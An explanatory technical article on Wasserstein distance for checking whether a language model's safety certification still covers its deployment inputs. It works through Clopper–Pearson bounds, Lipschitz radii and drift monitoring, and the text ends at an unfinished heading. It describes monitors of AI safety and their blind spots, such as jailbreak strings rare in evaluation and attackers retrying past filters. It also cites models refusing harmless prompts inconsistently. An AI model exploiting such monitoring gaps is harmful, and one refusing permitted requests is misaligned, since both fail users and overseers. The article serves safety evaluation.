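# Wasserstein distance as a test of whether a safety certification still covers a deployed model's inputs

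## What a safety certification assumes about inputs, and what the distance measures

Before releasing a model, developers test it on a sample of inputs and state a limit on how often it behaves harmfully. Users' inputs may be quite different from that sample, and the limit may not hold for them. The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so it can be used to measure how far the inputs have moved from the sample.

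A safety certification is a bound, with a confidence level, on a model's rate of harmful behaviour. The developer infers the bound from tests on a collection of inputs called the evaluation set.

### From 12 failures to a bound of 0.65%

In this invented example, a developer wants to certify that its assistant replies harmfully to fewer than 1% of prompts. Testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from the traffic they expect, and graders find 12 harmful replies, or 0.4%. Another 3,000 prompts might have produced 9 or 20 harmful replies, so the developer needs an upper bound on the true rate that accounts for chance variation between samples.

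Clopper and Pearson published the usual method in 1934. The statistician tries out candidate values for the true rate p and rejects those under which so low a count would be too great a stroke of luck. If p were 0.5%, a sample of 3,000 would contain 15 harmful replies on average, and 12 or fewer would turn up about one time in four, so 0.5% remains plausible. If p were 1%, the average would be 30, and 12 or fewer would turn up in only about 2 samples out of 10,000. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to exactly 5%:

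Σ (k = 0 to 12) C(3000, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(3000 − k) = 0.05

C(3000, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of 3,000. The solution is p ≈ 0.647%, which rounds to 0.65%. The certified limit is 1%, so the developer has a margin of 0.35 percentage points, or 0.0035 as a fraction.

The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If the developer repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. Statisticians call an interval with this property exact. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), the Clopper–Pearson interval is by far the most widely used exact interval, and some regulators insist on exact intervals. Guaranteeing the 5% limit often makes the bound somewhat higher than necessary.

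This arithmetic treats the 3,000 prompts as independent draws from one distribution, and p is the average chance of harm over that distribution. So p depends on the prompts as well as the assistant. The same assistant has a different p for schoolchildren's homework questions than for messages from people trying to break it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a benchmark that finds no harm therefore implies nothing about deployment without an added assumption linking the test prompts to the deployment prompts. That assumption can fail badly. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a report on a competition entry, describes a safety classifier that scored 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on test data from a shifted distribution.

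### What a published certificate covers

Researchers who publish certificates for language models tend to be explicit about this condition. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify a judge, a language model that reads a prompt and another model's reply and labels the pair safe or unsafe. They bound how often the judge errs, not how often the other model does harm. Their method comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that bounds a model's error on new data using its error on the sample and a penalty for complexity. They measure complexity as the number of bits needed to write down what the judge learned in fine-tuning. For one judge with 8 billion parameters, the smallest update takes 80 bits. On the largest dataset, which has about 300,000 labelled pairs, standard fine-tuning updates take between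 0.8 million and 28 million bits and yield no useful bound. With the compact updates, the certified error ceilings on that dataset lie between 16.9% and 22.6% at 95% confidence.

The certificate holds on condition that four things stay the same between certification and deployment:

- the weights of the model that writes the replies;
- its decoding procedure, that is, the rule and settings by which it picks each next word;
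- its system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before any user's message;
- the distribution of prompts.

One of the four datasets consists entirely of jailbreak attempts. Lamb and colleagues still obtain a valid certificate for it, because the condition is that later prompts come from the same distribution, whatever they contain. If the distribution changes, the certificate must be recomputed. For an existing judge, this takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

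Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, give a similar warning about a certificate based on the Clopper–Pearson bound. They certify the share of attacks that a filter lets through, and write that a shift in the mix of attacks, the user population or the judge model can invalidate the result. Their guarantee also does not cover attackers who keep trying. When they allowed up to 100 attempts per attack, the share that got past one uncertified filter rose to 0.8. A filter with a certified limit of 0.10 stayed at or below 0.07, an encouraging result that the certificate did not guarantee.

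Whoever runs the model controls three of the four conditions: the weights, the decoding settings and the system prompt. They can log any change to these. The fourth condition, the distribution of prompts, depends on the users and can change without a log entry. Such a change has to be measured, and a distance between distributions is one possible way to do so.

### Covariate shift and conditional shift

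A harm rate can rise for two reasons that call for different checks. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs arrive, while the chance of harm for each given input stays the same. Conditional shift is a change in the chance of harm for given inputs, and it may leave the input distribution unchanged. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives clinical examples of both, and calls conditional shift "concept drift". A diagnostic model undergoes covariate shift when its hospital begins to see older patients, and new medical guidelines can cause conditional shift by changing the right answer for the same patient.

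Both can invalidate the hypothetical assistant's certification. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 evaluation prompts asked for role-play and led to 9 of the 12 harmful replies, while the other 2,700 led to 3. This example assumes that these sample rates are the true rates.

| Situation | Share of role-play prompts | Harm rate on role-play | Harm rate on the rest | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
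| Evaluation | 10% | 3% | 0.11% | 0.40% |
| Covariate shift: role-play becomes popular | 40% | 3% | 0.11% | 1.27% |
| Conditional shift: a new system prompt loosens the assistant | 10% | 10% | 0.11% | 1.10% |

Both shifts push the rate above the certified 1%, but only the covariate shift changes the distribution of prompts. Under the conditional shift that distribution stays the same, so any distance between the prompt distributions before and after the shift is zero. A model's settings can affect its replies even when the prompt is fixed. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled many replies to one prompt at two values of the temperature, a setting that governs how much chance enters the choice of words. They found no harmful replies at 0.7 and four at 1.0, though four is a small count.

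A monitor that measures only inputs therefore depends on the assumption that the probability of harm given an input has not changed. Dolin and colleagues note that this assumption usually can't be verified in practice without explicit testing. Testing it requires new labels, which are slow and expensive to obtain.

### Couplings and the cost of moving mass

Measuring how far prompts have moved requires giving each prompt a position. An embedding does this by representing a text as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, computed by a neural network. Networks trained for this purpose tend to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors. The straight-line distance between two vectors can then serve as the ground distance, the distance between two single inputs from which the distance between distributions is calculated.

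Monge wanted to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with as little hauling as possible. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) explains why his version of the problem may have no solution: he required all the sand from one spot to go to one destination, so a pile at a single point could never fill two separate holes. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed the sand to be split. His transport plan, called a coupling, specifies how much mass moves from each point of the first distribution to each point of the second. Monitoring needs splitting because the two samples can differ in size. If each of 3,000 evaluation prompts carries 1/3,000 of the mass and each of 10,000 recent prompts has room for 1/10,000, every evaluation prompt must spread its mass over at least four recent ones.

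The 1-Wasserstein distance, W1 for short, is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another:

W1(P, Q) = min over couplings γ of Σ γ(x, y) · d(x, y)

P can be the evaluation set and Q a deployment window, which is a batch of recent inputs to the deployed model. The ground distance from x to y is d(x, y), and γ(x, y) is the mass the plan moves from x to y. The mass sent from each x must add up to P's mass at x, and the mass received at each y must add up to Q's mass at y. The sum is over all pairs (x, y) and becomes an integral for continuous distributions.

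In a small example, one distribution puts a third of its mass on each of 0, 1 and 2, and the other puts a third on each of 1, 2 and 6. On a line, pairing the values in sorted order always gives an optimal plan for W1. So 0 goes to 1, 1 goes to 2, and 2 goes to 6, and the average distance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. No plan can do better, because the means are 1 and 3, and moving mass an average distance of less than 2 cannot shift the mean by 2.

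Another plan, which leaves the 1 and the 2 where they are and moves the 0 to 6, has the same average distance, (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2. W1 thus does not distinguish many short moves from one long one. When the inputs are prompts, a slight change in everybody's wording can produce the same W1 as the arrival of a small group with very unusual requests. The related distance W2 is the square root of the average squared distance. It penalises long moves more heavily, and under it only the sorted plan is optimal, with a value of √6, or about 2.45.

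The calculation is simpler still if all role-play prompts sit at one point and all other prompts sit at another, 2 units away. The covariate shift in the table moves 30% of the mass from one point to the other, so W1 = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. This result is in the units of the ground distance, and a different embedding would give a different figure for the same traffic.

### When two distributions do not overlap

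Two other common measures, total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare probabilities and do not depend on how far apart the points are. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q is the average of the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over draws from P, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to any event that has zero probability under Q. For {0, 1, 2} against {1, 2, 6}, total variation is 1/3, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite because the second set lacks a 0. If the 6 is changed to 600, both values stay the same, while W1 rises from 2 to 200.

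Total variation is at its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions don't overlap, however far apart they are. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives a simple example, with all the mass of one distribution at 0 and all the mass of the other at 10. W1 is 10, and it would be 1 if the masses were 1 apart. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same point with distributions on two parallel line segments a distance θ apart. W1 shrinks to zero with θ, but total variation stays at 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays infinite until the segments coincide, when both drop to 0.

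Apart from greetings and stock phrases, two people rarely type the same prompt word for word, so comparing exact texts would put total variation near 1 even in an ordinary week. This happens because total variation is itself a transport cost, as Chewi and colleagues show, with a ground distance of 1 between any two different points. Under that distance, a prompt with a corrected typo is as far from the original as a request for bomb-making instructions. W1 avoids this problem only to the extent that its ground distance reflects differences that matter for harm.

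### The monitoring task

Dolin and colleagues divide monitoring into two questions: whether the data have changed, and whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount. W1 between sets of inputs gives direct evidence on the first question.

1. Choose what to compare. The 3,000 evaluation prompts are the reference. The developer decides how many recent prompts make up a deployment window, and which embedding and ground distance to use.
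2. Compute W1 between the two samples. Because both are finite, the result is above zero even when nothing has changed.
3. Set a threshold. It can come from the variation that chance alone produces between samples, or from the margin of 0.0035 together with an assumption about how fast the chance of harm can change as a prompt moves.
4. Interpret a value above the threshold. A new group of users, a change in how the software formats prompts and a wave of attacks can all raise W1, and they differ greatly in what they mean for harm.
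5. Act. The developer may grade a fresh sample of replies, restrict the assistant's use in the meantime, or withdraw the certification and establish a new one on current prompts.

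## How far inputs may move before the certified limit fails

The W1 distance between the evaluation set and a deployment window has different units from the developer's margin of 0.0035, which is a difference between two harm rates. Comparing them requires knowing how much the chance of harm can change per unit of distance.

### A bound on the change in the harm rate

Let g(x) be the chance that the assistant replies harmfully to prompt x. Its Lipschitz constant L is the most that this chance can change per unit of distance d, so |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of prompts x and y. The harm rate is the average of g over the distribution of prompts, which is P in evaluation and Q in deployment.

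Take the coupling γ that turns P into Q at the least average distance. Mass that travels from x to y replaces a chance of harm g(x) with g(y), and the two differ by at most L · d(x, y). Adding up all the journeys gives

rate(Q) − rate(P) = Σ γ(x, y) · [g(y) − g(x)] ≤ L · Σ γ(x, y) · d(x, y) = L · W1(P, Q)

So the harm rate in deployment exceeds the rate in evaluation by at most L times W1, provided that g itself stays the same. A theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality adds that no smaller bound holds for every function with the same Lipschitz constant:

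W1(P, Q) = sup over φ with Lip(φ) ≤ 1 of [mean of φ under Q − mean of φ under P]

Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ, and sup is the least upper bound over all such functions. In the earlier example with {0, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 6}, the function φ(x) = x reaches this bound because the difference between the means equals W1.

The role-play example also reaches the bound. The two kinds of prompt are 2 units apart and their chances of harm differ by 2.89 percentage points, so L is 0.0289/2, or about 0.0144. The covariate shift had a W1 of 0.6, so the bound allows a rise of 0.6L, or 0.87 percentage points, which equals the rise in the previous section's table.

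### The certified radius

The certified limit holds for any shift where L · W1 is smaller than the margin, so the certified radius is the margin divided by L. The margin is measured from the upper bound of 0.65%, not from the observed 0.4%.

| Assumed L | Distance over which the chance of harm could go from 0 to 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.007 |
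| 2 | 0.5 | 0.00175 |

These values of L are invented, and the smaller ones are more restrictive than they look. Many embedding networks scale every vector to length 1, so any two prompts are at most 2 units apart. With L = 0.05, the probability of causing harm could then differ by at most 10 percentage points between any two prompts. If one jailbreak works every time and another prompt never leads to harm, L must be at least 0.5, and the radius is at most 0.007.

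In these terms, the certificate that Lamb and colleagues give for judges has a radius of zero.

### The same questions under a new template

In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the L · W1 bound for predictors in general, explicitly assuming covariate shift. They show why the assumption is needed with an example in which W1 between the inputs is arbitrarily small but every correct label flips from 0 to 1, raising the predictor's error rate from 0 to 100%.

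Rewriting a prompt template has a milder effect on language models. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies systems that answer a question only when the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold under a standard template, with a risk budget of 10%. The risk was 7.8% under a template with formal academic phrasing, but rose to 20.3% under one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, because that template changed the distribution of the uncertainty scores.

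If users' questions come from the same pool, a monitor that embeds only those questions measures no shift with either template. Embedding the full text, including the template, would reveal the change, but the distance would not distinguish the harmless template from the damaging one. A log of template edits is the better safeguard here.

### Lipschitz constants of language models

Nobody knows L for a deployed language model, and the constants researchers can prove for such networks are of little use. Language models are transformers, which are built around self-attention, an operation that updates the representation of each word using those of other words. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the bound for standard self-attention grows with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors, so no finite constant covers all conceivable inputs. *Memory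 Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats this as a minor obstacle, since real inputs come from a finite set and are therefore bounded. This shows that a finite constant exists for real inputs, but it may still be enormous.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how large a transformer's Lipschitz bound becomes at different levels of accuracy. The exact Lipschitz constant is computationally hard to find, so they bounded each component of the network and combined the results. They then constrained the weights during training to keep the combined bound low. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

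Using that figure for L would give the running example a radius of 3.5 × 10^−267. The true constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the largest activation inside the network with the 10^264 bound was only 160, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the network operates far from the worst case. But a certificate has to cover the worst case, and typical behaviour doesn't bound it.

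The radius requires an L that bounds how much the assistant's behaviour can change per unit of distance in the monitor's embedding space. Newhouse and colleagues bound how much a network's output changes with its own input vectors, so even a tight constant of that kind for the assistant would not be the required L. The monitor measures distance with a separate embedding network, which may place two prompts very close together although they differ in a detail to which the assistant reacts strongly.

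The developer could try to estimate L from graded prompts. For each of many pairs of prompts, it would sample enough replies to estimate each prompt's chance of harm, then divide the difference between the two chances by the distance between the prompts. Apart from sampling noise, the largest ratio found is a lower bound on L, because an untested pair may have a larger ratio. A lower bound on L gives only an upper bound on the radius, but a guarantee needs a lower bound on the radius.

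### Paraphrases and thresholds

The radius also depends on a ground distance under which nearby prompts carry similar risks. Evidence on refusals suggests that this assumption can fail even for very similar prompts. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a set of about 10,000 harmless but risky-looking prompts from 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% to 62% across models, and the models sometimes refused one wording after accepting a near-equivalent. They ran each model at temperature 0, so random sampling does not explain these differences.

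A paraphrase entered the collection if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, which for vectors of length 1 means a distance of at most 0.89. If a model accepts the original and refuses the paraphrase, its chance of refusal jumps from 0 to 1 within that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1.1. Closer pairs with opposite outcomes raise this lower bound. The requests were harmless, so the experiment did not measure how often harmful replies flip in the same way. If the model's refusals of dangerous requests are as sensitive to paraphrasing, its Lipschitz constant for harm is above 1 and its certified radius is about 0.003 or less.

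A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, but a weaker bound is sometimes available. *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) derives one for a detector that flags texts as machine-written when their score exceeds a threshold. The flag jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, but the score changes by at most 2κ per unit of embedding distance, where κ is a known scale factor. For any chosen width ε, a shift can push a human-written text over the threshold only if the text already scored within ε of it or its embedding moved by more than ε/(2κ). Since the average movement is W1, the share of texts that move that far is at most 2κ · W1/ε.

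The rate of false accusations therefore rises by at most the sum of the two shares, plus a small term for calibration on a finite sample. As an invented example, let κ be 1 and ε be 0.1, and suppose that 1% of human texts score within 0.1 below the threshold. A shift of 0.001 can then raise the rate by up to 3 percentage points, 1 from the first share and 2 from the second.

Liang and Li can do this because their score is a simple linear function of the embedding in which they measure the shift. For the assistant, the corresponding calculation requires the share of evaluation prompts that lie close to at least one prompt that gets a harmful reply. A search for such neighbours can miss some, so it may underestimate this share.

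### Harm in a region that the evaluation almost never samples

Suppose an odd string of characters makes the assistant comply with any request, and 1 in 100,000 prompts in the evaluation distribution contains it. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 prompts doesn't include the string is (1 − 0.00001)^3000, or about 97%, so the developer would almost certainly see its 12 harmful replies and compute the same bound of 0.65%. That bound would be sound, because the string adds only 0.001 percentage points to the harm rate in evaluation.

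Then somebody posts the string on a forum, and 2% of deployment prompts contain it. The harm rate rises from 0.4% to about 2.4%. If adding the string moves a prompt's embedding by 0.5, the shift has a W1 of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, which is within both the 0.07 radius for L = 0.05 and the 0.014 radius for L = 0.25.

The inequality still holds, but the assumed values of L were wrong. The chance of harm climbs from near 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.5, so L is at least about 2 and the true radius is at most 0.00175. The evaluation data would not have revealed this. If none of the 3,000 replies had been harmful, the Clopper–Pearson bound would fall to 0.10% and the margin would grow to 0.9 percentage points, but the string would work as before and the rate in deployment would still reach 2%.

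Gokavarapu and colleagues prove the general form of the first step. However many points a tester samples, some models have a violating region so small that the test misses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Ruling this out requires assuming either that the dangerous region has a known minimum probability or that someone can certify the search as exhaustive. Neither assumption is realistic for free-form text, which makes this the most serious objection to a certified radius for an assistant. How much rare dangerous inputs weaken the distance as a practical warning sign is a separate, empirical question.

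### Certificates that supply their own constant

If L is unknown, one option is to change the system so that a constant follows from its design. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) does this with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to every input before the model processes it. Two inputs that are close together then produce nearly the same distribution of noisy inputs, so the model's average performance on them must be nearly the same, regardless of how the model works internally.

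Total variation between the two clouds limits the difference in performance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total variation at distance d is erf(d/(2√2σ)), where erf is the error function, which climbs from 0 towards 1. This curve flattens as d grows, so its average over all the journeys in a coupling is at most its value at the average distance. That yields the certificate:

|accuracy(P) − accuracy(Q)| ≤ erf(W1/(2√2σ))

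For small shifts, the right-hand side is about 0.4 · W1/σ, so the noise level σ sets the Lipschitz constant L. More noise makes L smaller but usually lowers accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the ResNet-110 classifier. They shifted the colour balance, the hue, and the brightness and saturation of the images. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. In a variant whose smoothing step picks a single colour channel at random, certified accuracy stayed at 87.1% however large the colour shift.

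The distance Kumar and colleagues use is infinite between two images with different labels, so no radius covers a change in the proportions of the classes. In the colour experiments it is also infinite between two images unless recolouring one produces the other. The certificate therefore covers the same photographs under different light, but new photographs would need a different distance. Kumar and colleagues also measured pixel distance, which covers attackers who alter images. Because W1 limits only the average alteration, the certificate holds even if an attacker alters only the vulnerable images, as long as the average stays within the limit.

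This is hard to apply to the assistant because its margin is so small. A shift of half the noise's standard deviation (σ) can reduce accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, which may be tolerable for a classifier with high accuracy, but a margin of 0.35 percentage points allows a shift of only 0.0088σ. Noise is also harder to add to a prompt than to a photograph, since changing a few words can change the request, and the certificate would cover only the assistant that receives noisy prompts. Kumar and colleagues note that fixed distance functions may not be suitable for some cases, including shifts in user preferences.

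Gokavarapu and colleagues instead compute the constant from the network. They multiply how fast the loss changes with the prediction by how fast the prediction changes with the input. Their worked example has inputs between 0 and 1, a predictor f(x) = wx + b and a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of prediction. The risk can then rise by at most |w| · W1, which is 0.06 for a slope of 2 and a shift of 0.03. For larger networks, they rely on methods that bound each layer in turn. These methods run quickly but may give loose bounds, while exact methods can take twice as many steps for each additional unit whose state is uncertain.

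Their proof has a gap that matters for safety. It compares the loss at two inputs as if both had the same distribution of correct labels, but that distribution usually differs between inputs. For example, a classifier that calls every message safe never changes its prediction, so its constant is 0 and the bound implies that its error rate can never rise under covariate shift. But its error rate rises whenever the share of unsafe messages grows. To repair the bound, L must also cover how fast the correct label changes with the input, which can't be determined from the network's weights. The worked example avoids the problem by keeping each input's label the same when the input moves, as Kumar and colleagues do.

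### The worst case within a given distance

A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains all distributions within a distance ρ of a reference distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation evaluates or trains a model against the worst distribution in such a ball. The worst harm rate is at most the reference rate plus L · ρ, by the bound above. If L is 0.05, the ceiling on the assistant's harm rate is 0.90% for a ball of radius 0.05 and 1.15% for one of radius 0.1, so the bound does not guarantee the certified limit for every distribution in the second ball.

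Recent theoretical work uses the same construction for other systems. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) places a ball around a distribution of tasks that a transformer must learn from examples in its prompt, and requires good performance on every task distribution in the ball. *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and defines the ball using W2. Since W1 never exceeds W2, a guarantee over a W1 ball also covers the W2 ball of the same radius.

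The method does not specify how to choose ρ. After deployment, a monitor can estimate it by measuring W1 and allowing for sampling error. Before deployment, someone has to guess it, and few developers have an intuition for how large a shift an embedding distance of 0.05 represents.

### The smallest shift that reaches the limit

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, fix an unacceptable level of performance and compute the smallest shift that would cause it. They compare this with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which gained credibility because only an implausibly strong hidden factor could otherwise have explained the data.

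The measure of shift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. The smallest shift that raises the average loss to the limit multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to e^(λR), where R is the loss on that case and λ is just large enough to reach the limit. This moves probability from low-loss cases to high-loss ones.

In the role-play example, if the sample rates are again treated as the true rates, the overall harm rate reaches 1% when the share of role-play prompts rises from 10% to 31%. This shift has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.16 and a W1 of 0.42. It is easier for the developer to judge whether such a change in its users is likely than to judge an abstract distance.

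Two models with the same average performance can differ in stability. Namkoong and colleagues trained two classifiers on data from 2015 to predict whether people use healthcare. The classifiers performed almost identically on other data from that year but diverged sharply in later years. Stability gets harder to estimate as the limit moves further above the average, because the estimate then depends on the rarest, highest-loss cases. The assistant's whole evaluation contains only 12 harmful replies, so its estimate would depend on very few observations.

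Their measure excludes any shift that puts probability where the original distribution has none. An estimate from a sample covers even fewer shifts, because it can only reweight prompts that the testers drew. It would give no weight to the odd string from the forum unless the evaluation set contained it.

Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow data points to move as well as change weight. They assign a penalty to each kind of change and find the combination with the smallest total penalty that brings the risk to the chosen limit. Making either penalty infinite rules out that kind of change, so an infinite penalty on movement recovers the earlier approach, which only reweights the data. They applied the criterion to predictions of income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19.

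A duality theorem replaces the search over all possible distributions with an optimisation over one or two numbers and a smaller search for each data point. When each outcome is either right or wrong, the smaller search amounts to finding the nearest input on which the model fails. The smallest shift that breaks the certified limit moves only the points that are close to a failure.

Measuring stability by W1 shows how little movement can use up the developer's whole margin. Suppose that at least 0.35% of the evaluation mass consists of prompts with safe replies that each have a failing neighbour 0.3 away. Moving 0.35% of the mass to those neighbours uses up the margin, but W1 is only 0.0035 × 0.3, or about 0.001. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that elicit harm, can find failing neighbours but may miss closer ones. The computed stability is therefore only an upper limit on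 the true stability.

### Distances beyond the radius

If L is valid and there is no conditional shift, the certification still holds when W1 is below the certified radius, allowing for sampling error in both the harm rate and the distance. When W1 is above the radius, the guarantee no longer holds, but the harm rate may still be below the limit.

In the role-play example, the guarantee fails before the harm rate passes the 1% limit. With L = 0.0144, the certified radius is 0.24, which corresponds to a role-play share of 22%. At a share of 25%, W1 is 0.30 and the guarantee no longer holds, but the harm rate is only 0.83%. It does not pass 1% until the share reaches 31%. The guarantee does not cover shares between 22% and 31% because the developer cannot rule out that the true harm rate in evaluation was 0.65% rather than 0.4%.

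W1 also doesn't distinguish shifts that raise the harm rate from shifts that lower it. Suppose that half of all traffic turns into arithmetic homework, which never leads to harm and lies 1 unit from everything else. W1 is then 0.5, seven times the radius for L = 0.05, but the harm rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. An equally large shift towards jailbreaks would give the same W1.

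## Choosing the evaluation sample, the deployment window and the representation

Before computing W1, the developer has to choose a reference sample, a window of recent inputs, what counts as one input, and a way to turn each input into numbers.

### The reference sample

The bound in the previous section compares the harm rate in deployment with the rate on the distribution that the testers sampled, so the reference has to be the evaluation set. Drift monitors for ordinary classifiers often use the training data instead. Suppose the assistant's training data lie 0.3 from its evaluation set, and a deployment window matches the training data exactly. A monitor that compares the window with the training data returns a value near zero, even though the window is 0.3 from the prompts that support the certification. That distance is more than four times the largest radius in the previous section's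 table.

A certification based on a standard safety benchmark can fail to cover a deployed model's inputs from the first day, because such benchmarks deliberately collect unusual prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400) with 9,089 first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. Kaur represented the texts both as weighted counts of words and word pairs (TF-IDF), compressed to 100 dimensions, and as 384-dimensional embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder.

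| Representation | Average similarity within the benchmarks | Average similarity between benchmarks and user queries |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.18 | 0.057 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | 0.055 |

Kaur also computed a sliced Wasserstein distance, averaging one-dimensional distances over 500 random projections. The two benchmarks, both collections of harmful prompts, were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from ordinary user queries (0.014 to 0.020).

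Kaur does not report a null distance, the value the estimator returns when both samples come from the same distribution. Without it, a reader can't tell directly how much of the 0.014 is due to chance. A rough calculation for vectors of length 1 in 384 dimensions puts the null distance at about 0.004 for samples of 400 and 520, so chance probably accounts for only a small part of the measured distance.

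If the similarities are average cosine similarities between pairs of prompts, they also imply a lower limit on the full W1, which is at least the distance between the two sets' mean vectors. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity within a set is the squared length of its mean, and the average similarity between two sets is the dot product of their means. A within-set similarity of 0.19 and a between-set similarity of 0.055 therefore put the means, and so W1, at no less than 0.31. The sliced figures are much smaller because a random direction in 384 dimensions captures only about 4% of such a gap. If the assistant's certification were based on AdvBench, its first week of ordinary traffic would lie far outside every radius in the previous section's table.

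The measurement covers only ordinary use. Kaur notes that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public corpus of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of none.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that representative samples also predict behaviour better. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. With prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before, the figure was 54% on the same categories.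 Such prompts are still useful for finding rare failures that a random sample would miss.

The hypothetical developer drew its 3,000 prompts from expected traffic, but logs of past traffic have gaps. Williams and colleagues had to leave out business customers, API traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and they used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. A developer with similar gaps should measure W1 on the first deployment window instead of assuming it starts near zero. Outside auditors have no logs, so Williams and colleagues also tested WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Predictions based on it were weaker but still informative.

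### Comparing by component

Deployment traffic mixes ordinary questions, misuse, deliberate attacks, several languages and often several products. In Kaur's template for reporting evaluations, evaluators give the distance to each component of this mixture. A single pooled distance can stay small even when a small component changes a lot, because a component with share s whose prompts move by an average distance δ adds at most s · δ to W1.

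The shares can be very small. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend weighting results by how common each kind of harm is in real traffic. They illustrate this with shares from WildChat:

| Category | Share of queries | Expected number in a random sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 1.5 |
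| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 4 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 24 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 178 |

If every self-harm prompt in such traffic moved by a full unit, the pooled W1 would rise by at most 0.0005. A sample of one or two prompts is also far too small to estimate a separate distance. For the rarest categories, the developer can only track their share of traffic and collect extra prompts for testing.

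Where a component is large enough, the bound from the previous section applies within it:

rate(Q) ≤ Σ v_k · [r_k + L_k · W1(P_k, Q_k)]

Here v_k is the share of component k in the deployment window, r_k is an upper bound on its harm rate in evaluation, and L_k is the Lipschitz constant among its prompts. P_k and Q_k are the distributions of those prompts in evaluation and deployment. The developer can count the shares directly, so accounting for a change in the mix alone requires no assumption about L.

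In the role-play example, the evaluation found 9 harmful replies to 300 role-play prompts and 3 to the other 2,700. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer bounds each rate at 97.5% confidence and gets upper bounds of 5.6% and 0.32%. With role-play at 10% of traffic, the combined bound is 0.85%, well above the pooled 0.65%. If the prompts within each component stay the same, the 1% limit is guaranteed to hold until role-play reaches just under 13% of traffic. The figure in the previous section was 22%, but it depended on an assumed value for L. Grading more role-play prompts would recover part of the difference.

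The method needs a classifier that assigns prompts to components the same way in both samples. Prompts that fit no other component should go into a separate one, since a new kind of attack would probably be assigned to it.

### What counts as one input

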